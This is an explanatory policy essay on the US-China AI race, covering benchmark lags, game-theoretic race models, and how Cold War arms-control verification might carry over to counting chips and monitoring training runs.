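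The choice of scale explains part of the disagreement. With scores on Epoch AI's index rising 14 points a year, a seven-month lag is about eight points. That is only about 5 per cent of the roughly 152 points scored by GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025. The AI Index gave Anthropic's best model a lead of 2.7 per cent in March 2026. A small difference in scores can therefore represent several months of progress, and a headline about parity can encourage threat inflation even if the scores are correct.

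Estimates of how far a model lags also depend on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's V4 model was about two months behind the leading American models according to the company's own results from April 2026, but about eight months behind according to CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and included some that DeepSeek could not have seen. V4 scored 90 per cent on a public science exam, against 91 for Opus 4.6, but only 44 per cent on CAISI's private software test, against 60 for Opus 4.6.

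CAISI is not neutral, because it is part of an official effort to advance American leadership in AI, but its result is close to Epoch AI's average. CAISI also measured the lag between American and Chinese AI from long-term trend lines. scaling01 notes that this method can hide a sudden change, so it might be slow to show a real Chinese breakthrough.

Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) conveys the alarm when Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026. CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then tested the model on cyberattack tasks and, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed it significantly below the newest leading models. But UK AISI had also found that two earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, matched the cyber skills of American models released only four to seven months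 before them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the lag for models with publicly available weights had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The alarm exaggerated Kimi K3's cyber ability, but anyone who dismissed the model because of one poor result would have missed that the lag was shrinking.

Chinese estimates of the United States are harder to check, because much of the public evidence consists of remarks by company leaders. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome American restrictions on compute and that Chinese models rivalled American ones. Three months later Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI found to be the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American ones. The claim about compute also looks too strong, because a year after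 the executive made it, Horinger had only 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. In January 2026 eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported that Chinese technology leaders were tempering expectations about the race.

Huawei sells AI chips, so it had a commercial reason to be optimistic. American forecasts can also serve a policy goal. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia, and uses this to argue for keeping export controls. Outsiders will probably still have to estimate Huawei's 2027 production to test that prediction.

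## What accepted transparency between AI rivals would require

Governments or companies could agree to show each other the parts of their AI projects that outsiders cannot see, as the superpowers did with their missiles. This would help only if disclosure calmed the race, but two formal models suggest that it could sometimes make the race more dangerous.

### When knowing more makes a race riskier

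*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a number μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

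Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also roughly what it can expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. These two amounts are equal when *s* is Δ/*e*, so the leader can raise its safety to that level but no further without tempting its rival to overtake it. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader who is 0.8 ahead accepts a 20 per cent risk of disaster, while one who is 0.2 ahead accepts 80 per cent.

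When teams know only their own capabilities, a strong team can be careful because it is probably ahead, and only weak teams take large risks. When teams do not know even their own, nobody can tell whether cutting corners would make the difference. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
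|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that more information increases the danger, but the fourth row is an exception. Two teams with moderate enmity are safer when each knows the other's capability, provided that risk-taking matters a lot compared with ability. In the safest column, teams don't know even their own capability, and a treaty could not bring that about. Developers in 2013 may have had little idea how close they were to powerful AI, but companies now have their own test results.

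Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model of two states, the one with the higher score does not always win. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is:

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and *m* is the race's "decisiveness". A state that scores 0.1 higher than its rival wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if *m* is 6 and 88 per cent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model.

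They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that open knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9, open knowledge stops being safer when decisiveness, *m*, reaches about 6. When knowledge is open, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close may cut safety drastically. Close rivals have less reason to do this when luck largely decides the winner, because cutting safety then gains them little.

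Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people will think a race more decisive when they expect quick and predictable progress. In their example, the atomic bomb, scientists still published important results early on, when estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. As the uncertainty shrank, the United States turned to secrecy and spent far more. If AI developers come to believe that a lead of a few months would settle the race, publishing exactly how close they are could be harmful.

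Both models leave out threat inflation. Their teams do not know a rival's exact capability, but they know the true range and how likely each value is. American analysts in 1960 had no such knowledge of the Soviet missile force. Emery-Xu and his co-authors cite other work in which overestimating a rival leads a state to put too much into speed. Correcting such mistakes is a benefit of transparency that neither model can measure.

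They do use the missile gap as an example of the danger of private information, and suggest that the United States might have built up more slowly if the Soviet Union had revealed what it had. But the United States built most of its 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning that it was ahead. The space race fits their theory better, because Washington learned from the first Sputnik launch that it had a close rival, and Eisenhower then gave the American satellite programme more priority.

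The teams in both models also learn about each other's capability but never observe each other's precautions, and they cannot make an agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) comes closer to the problem a treaty would address. In its model, firms facing a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When they cannot monitor each other well, each keeps going, hoping the other will stop first. Better monitoring of who has stopped would help, even if knowing more about who is ahead would not.

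Under an AI agreement, rivals would do best to disclose what they are doing, such as whether a large training run is under way and what precautions apply to it, but as little as possible about how good their models are. The two kinds of information cannot be fully separated, because a count of chips also reveals how fast its owner could catch up.

### Seven functions and their AI counterparts

The Cold War arrangements did several different jobs, and an agreement on AI would need something to do each of them.

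| What the Cold War arrangements provided | Nearest AI counterpart | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A countable object: the missile launcher | AI chips, and training runs measured in operations | Outsiders can estimate the chips at large sites, but rivals have no agreed count |
| Detection before the advantage is usable: silos took many months to build | Records that reveal a large training run while it is under way | Construction is visible; monitoring of runs is only proposed |
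| Protected observation: Article XII of the ABM Treaty | A promise not to hide chips or obstruct the other side's monitoring | Proposed in draft form |
| Declared data that can be cross-checked: New START's database and inspections | Declarations of chips and runs, checked against site visits, power use and repeated calculations | Inspectors could count chips now; checks on runs need more research |
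| Evidence that can be shown: Open Skies film | Logs and test results from hardware that both sides trust | Basic versions are on sale, but a government might defeat them |
| A forum for doubts: the Standing Consultative Commission | A joint technical body that can ask for access | The US-China AI dialogue exists but has no announced role in checking compliance |
| Gain for both sides: limits on a rival's forces and less fear of surprise | Warning of a rival's advance, less pressure to cut safety, access to chips | Disputed, especially for the side that is ahead |

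Chips are a poorer unit to count than launchers, because a chip fits in a suitcase and can do harmless work for years before its owner uses it to train a dangerous model. But few companies make advanced chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear good has six to 59 manufacturers. He proposes a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique identifier, with random audits to check whether it is still where its owner says. New START tracked missiles in much the same way.

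### The main proposals

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how one government could locate another's chips, check that they are not being used for a large training run, and confirm that test results come from the right model. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many smaller sites.

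Inspectors could start on the first task now by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed. A chip could also report its location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. However, anyone who extracts the secret key that identifies a chip can make that chip appear to be somewhere else.

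Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. One proposal is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 could have fast links inside it and a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry answers to users, but not the much larger exchanges of data that training requires. Inspectors would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think these limits would need only minor changes to existing technology. They also describe a secure processor that would sit beside each chip, compare the chip's memory with its declared task and destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Most of the mechanisms in their report need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology.

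Baker and colleagues arrange similar ideas into six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement without the others. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Their proposal covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. A complete scheme has to check the uses a developer declares and rule out undeclared ones. A perfect log from every known chip would not reveal a hidden data centre, so the human layers matter even if the devices work. A large secret project needs many engineers, any of whom might talk, but a government could reduce that risk by choosing a few loyal people and watching them closely.

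These mechanisms are at very different stages of development.

| Mechanism | Stage |
|---|---|
| Satellite images and national intelligence | In use, without the other side's consent |
| Inspectors and cameras that count chips | No new technology needed, but the host must agree |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Little preparation needed; effectiveness uncertain |
| Chip features that run approved code without exposing it | On sale in basic form; possibly too weak to resist a government |
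| Ways of measuring how much secret information a check reveals | Demonstrated on six limited tasks |
| Limits on the links between groups of chips | Proposed, using mostly existing technology |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Proposed; researchers still have to solve design and security problems |
| Power meters combined with repeated calculations | Proposed; needs tamper-proof equipment and computers that both sides trust |

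*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than people. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The upper limit is low, since xAI used about 500 times as much computing to train Grok 4. The United States and China would lead the treaty's executive council.

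The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalent chips together outside a monitored site. An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion operations a second at low precision. If 16 of them averaged 30 per cent of that speed, they would take 12 days to reach the lower threshold and more than three years to reach the upper one. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore break the rules on approval fairly quickly but would struggle to complete a prohibited run. A government that secretly linked hundreds of such groups of chips could complete one much faster.

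Scher and colleagues intend the draft to accommodate each country's own information gathering and to support independent American and Chinese verification of compliance. Of the proposals, this comes closest to Article XII's ban on interference. That ban was easy to define for satellites because they stayed outside Soviet and American territory. Much of the useful intelligence about AI would come from spies and hacking, and no government is likely to promise not to interfere with those. A realistic non-interference clause would cover satellites, agreed sensors and inspectors' equipment, and would forbid deliberately hiding chips from them.

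Under the draft treaty, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose sensitive information, and the restrictions would extend to research. The draft accepts these serious drawbacks on the grounds that the alternative could be human extinction, and acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. A government that rates the danger lower would have little reason to sign, though it might still want some of the monitoring.

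### One declared training run

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China could train models as large as they liked but would declare every training run above an agreed size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Each would gain warning of what the other was about to do. The hypothetical details below show how precise the checking would have to be.

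Suppose the agreed threshold is 10²⁵ operations. A developer with 120,000 H100-equivalent chips at one site plans to use 100,000 of them for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of Grok 4's. At 30 per cent of the chips' top speed, the run will take 96 days.

1. **Declaration.** National law requires the developer to report the site, the number of chips, the planned operations and the dates. Its government passes the report to a joint technical secretariat before the run begins.
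2. **Counting.** Inspectors compare the chips at the site with the registry. Cameras or seals then make it hard to move any out.
3. **Checking the run.** The chips produce records that show signs of any tampering, and the developer regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model. The secretariat picks short stretches of the run at random and repeats them on computers that both governments trust.
4. **Accounting for the rest.** The developer has to explain what the other 20,000 chips did during the 96 days.

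The third step could require fairly little computation. If each stretch is one hundred-thousandth of the run, 20 stretches come to 10²³ operations, which a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips could repeat in about two days. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the record, 20 random checks would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one false stretch, the same odds as for overloaded missiles under New START. This assumes that a repeated calculation gives a recognisably similar result and that the developer cannot invent data that passes the test. Baker and colleagues list preventing such invention among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

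The fourth step is much more demanding. Over 96 days the whole site can supply about 278 million chip-hours, and an undeclared run at the threshold would need only 4.6 million of them, or 1.7 per cent. The secretariat would therefore have to account for more than 98 per cent of the site's computing, and estimates made from outside the site are far too rough for that.

Now suppose that power meters show 5 per cent more computing than the records account for. That is about 14 million chip-hours, enough for three undeclared runs at the threshold. The developer says that equipment failed and engineers had to repeat some work, which is plausible. The secretariat asks to see the logs for the 20,000 chips and to interview the engineers. The host government replies that some of those chips were doing military work.

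The Standing Consultative Commission could leave such a question open from one session to the next, because an unfinished silo or radar was not yet dangerous. The 20,000 spare chips, however, could complete an undeclared run at the threshold in less than ten days, and the developer could then copy the model and store it anywhere. A challenge would therefore have to be resolved within days, and the two governments would have to decide beforehand what counts as a serious breach. Daley suggests stricter inspection or the loss of market access as penalties, and wants monitoring to continue throughout a run so that it gives warning before the run ends.

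The governments would also have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about acceptable risk and did not come from seismology. The treaty that followed left out underground tests. An opponent of an AI agreement could similarly treat any way of hiding 1.7 per cent of a site's computing as proof that verification is impossible.

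### Stolen models and trade secrets

Inspections could expose a developer's most valuable property. An inspector who sees a warhead learns something about its design but cannot leave with a working copy, whereas anyone who copies the file of numbers that make up a trained model, called its weights, has the model. If inspectors checked a training run by repeating part of it, the developer would also have to give them an unfinished version of the model and some of its data. This is a severe form of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

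Some checks carry little risk of exposing secrets. Inspectors can count chips without seeing any code, and they can limit the links between chips without learning what the chips calculate. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be in use for an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing about what it is calculating. For more intrusive checks, both sides could approve a program in advance and run it inside a sealed part of the chip that reveals only the final answer.

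Even limited information, however, reveals more as it accumulates. A series of reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its equipment is, and a rival could combine them with satellite pictures and job advertisements. It could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a country to restrict its data, which creates more doubt and leads to demands for more access. He proposes that each side be able to check exactly what the other has collected and kept. Researchers have shown how to measure such leaks in a few small tasks, but not for a whole agreement between hostile governments.

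The objection is therefore much stronger against inspecting training runs than against counting chips. An agreement could start with counting chips and add other checks as the technology improves, though for several years each side would learn little from it about how the other was using its chips.

### No physical signature

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that AI models are harder to verify than missiles. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked the same. Experts from both sides could repeat the measurement and agree on the result. No comparable instrument can establish that an AI model is harmless. Researchers are studying what happens inside these models, but their methods do not yet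 give answers the whole field would accept.

Supporters of verification argue that inspectors can measure the industrial process instead of the model. A large training run needs chips, electricity, cooling and months of work, all of which leave physical traces. This approach suits the largest runs, but it will probably become less effective because better methods, including reasoning, can make a model more capable without a larger training run. An agreed threshold for training size would therefore let more capable models through over time.

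The 2025 draft treaty tries to address this by also restricting research into better methods. But research leaves even fewer physical traces than a finished model, and the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. A government that doubted the chip count would have more reason to doubt its rival's promise to restrict research.

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control and suggest confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information without setting limits. These require less of the technology, because a misleading statement does less damage when no limit depends on it. The Vienna Document is an earlier example.

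### A race to win for good

The superpowers accepted limits on missiles partly because neither could expect to escape retaliation. A country that expects AI to give it permanent dominance has no such reason to hold back. Daley concedes that if a large lead would be decisive and lasting, the leader would not want to give its rival any warning, however good the monitoring was. He says his scheme makes sense only if both sides expect the competition to continue.

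The leader might still prefer an agreement if it fears an accident or doubts that it will win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets the winner's advantage range from nothing to everything and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Suppose the winner gets everything, worth 1, and losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. A country certain of winning expects 0.85 from racing, while one that gives itself a 70 per cent chance expects about 0.6 and would gain from any agreement worth more than that.

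A leader that doubts it will win therefore finds an agreement more attractive, which creates a problem for transparency. The leader might lose interest in the agreement if declarations showed that it was further ahead than it had thought. If they showed that the rival was very close, both might cut their precautions, as in the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that much depends on hostility. When rivals are only moderately hostile, a country that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

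Belfield proposes a different incentive, selling advanced chips only to countries that accept inspection. This would appeal to states that cannot make their own. It would appeal less to China, which already fills data centres with Huawei's chips. But China is short of computing power, so access to American chips would still be valuable.

The lack of parity is the hardest of these objections to answer, because better technology cannot remove it. The objection applies most strongly to limits on AI and to advance notice of training runs. But whichever side is ahead, both can gain from a promise to report accidents, and American and Chinese officials have so far concentrated on that.

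### Evaluators, a dialogue and a hotline

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Such evaluators could see unreleased models, which no satellite can, and might notice a dangerous ability before anyone used it. They would also provide some evidence from someone other than the developer. But both companies are American, and a Chinese official has little reason to trust an evaluator admitted by one of them. To reassure a rival, the evaluators would need to include people the rival trusts, or use tests whose results it could check.

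On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) kept the word AI. The commitments in the two versions were otherwise much the same. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump had written before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and Xi called for keeping it under human control.

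The White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel and, as the Greek technology site InfoCom observed, did not specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes several American experts on what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

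In a speech in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences and said they would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were about to meet again.

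| Arrangement | Requirement it could meet | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Early detection, and evidence from outside the company | A reason for a foreign rival to trust them |
| US-China dialogue | A forum for doubts | Agreed rules, declarations and a right to ask for access |
| Incident channel | Quick warning after an accident, which serves both sides | A threshold for reporting and a way to check reports |
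| Shared testing methods | A first step towards evidence that both sides accept | Access to each other's models |

Nothing in the September announcements or Bessent's account of the dialogue requires either country to declare its chips or training runs, admit inspectors or refrain from interfering with the other's monitoring. The incident channel most resembles the 1988 agreement on notifying each other of missile launches. The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate cyberattack, but that country would be just as unsure how far ahead the other was.

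Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He said the United States has an advantage, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Technical work could still go ahead without a political agreement. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and governments later used some of that work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley recommends similar joint experiments on monitoring AI, beginning unofficially if necessary. The cycles would need to be much shorter, because a method that took twenty years to develop would be designed for a kind of training no longer in use.
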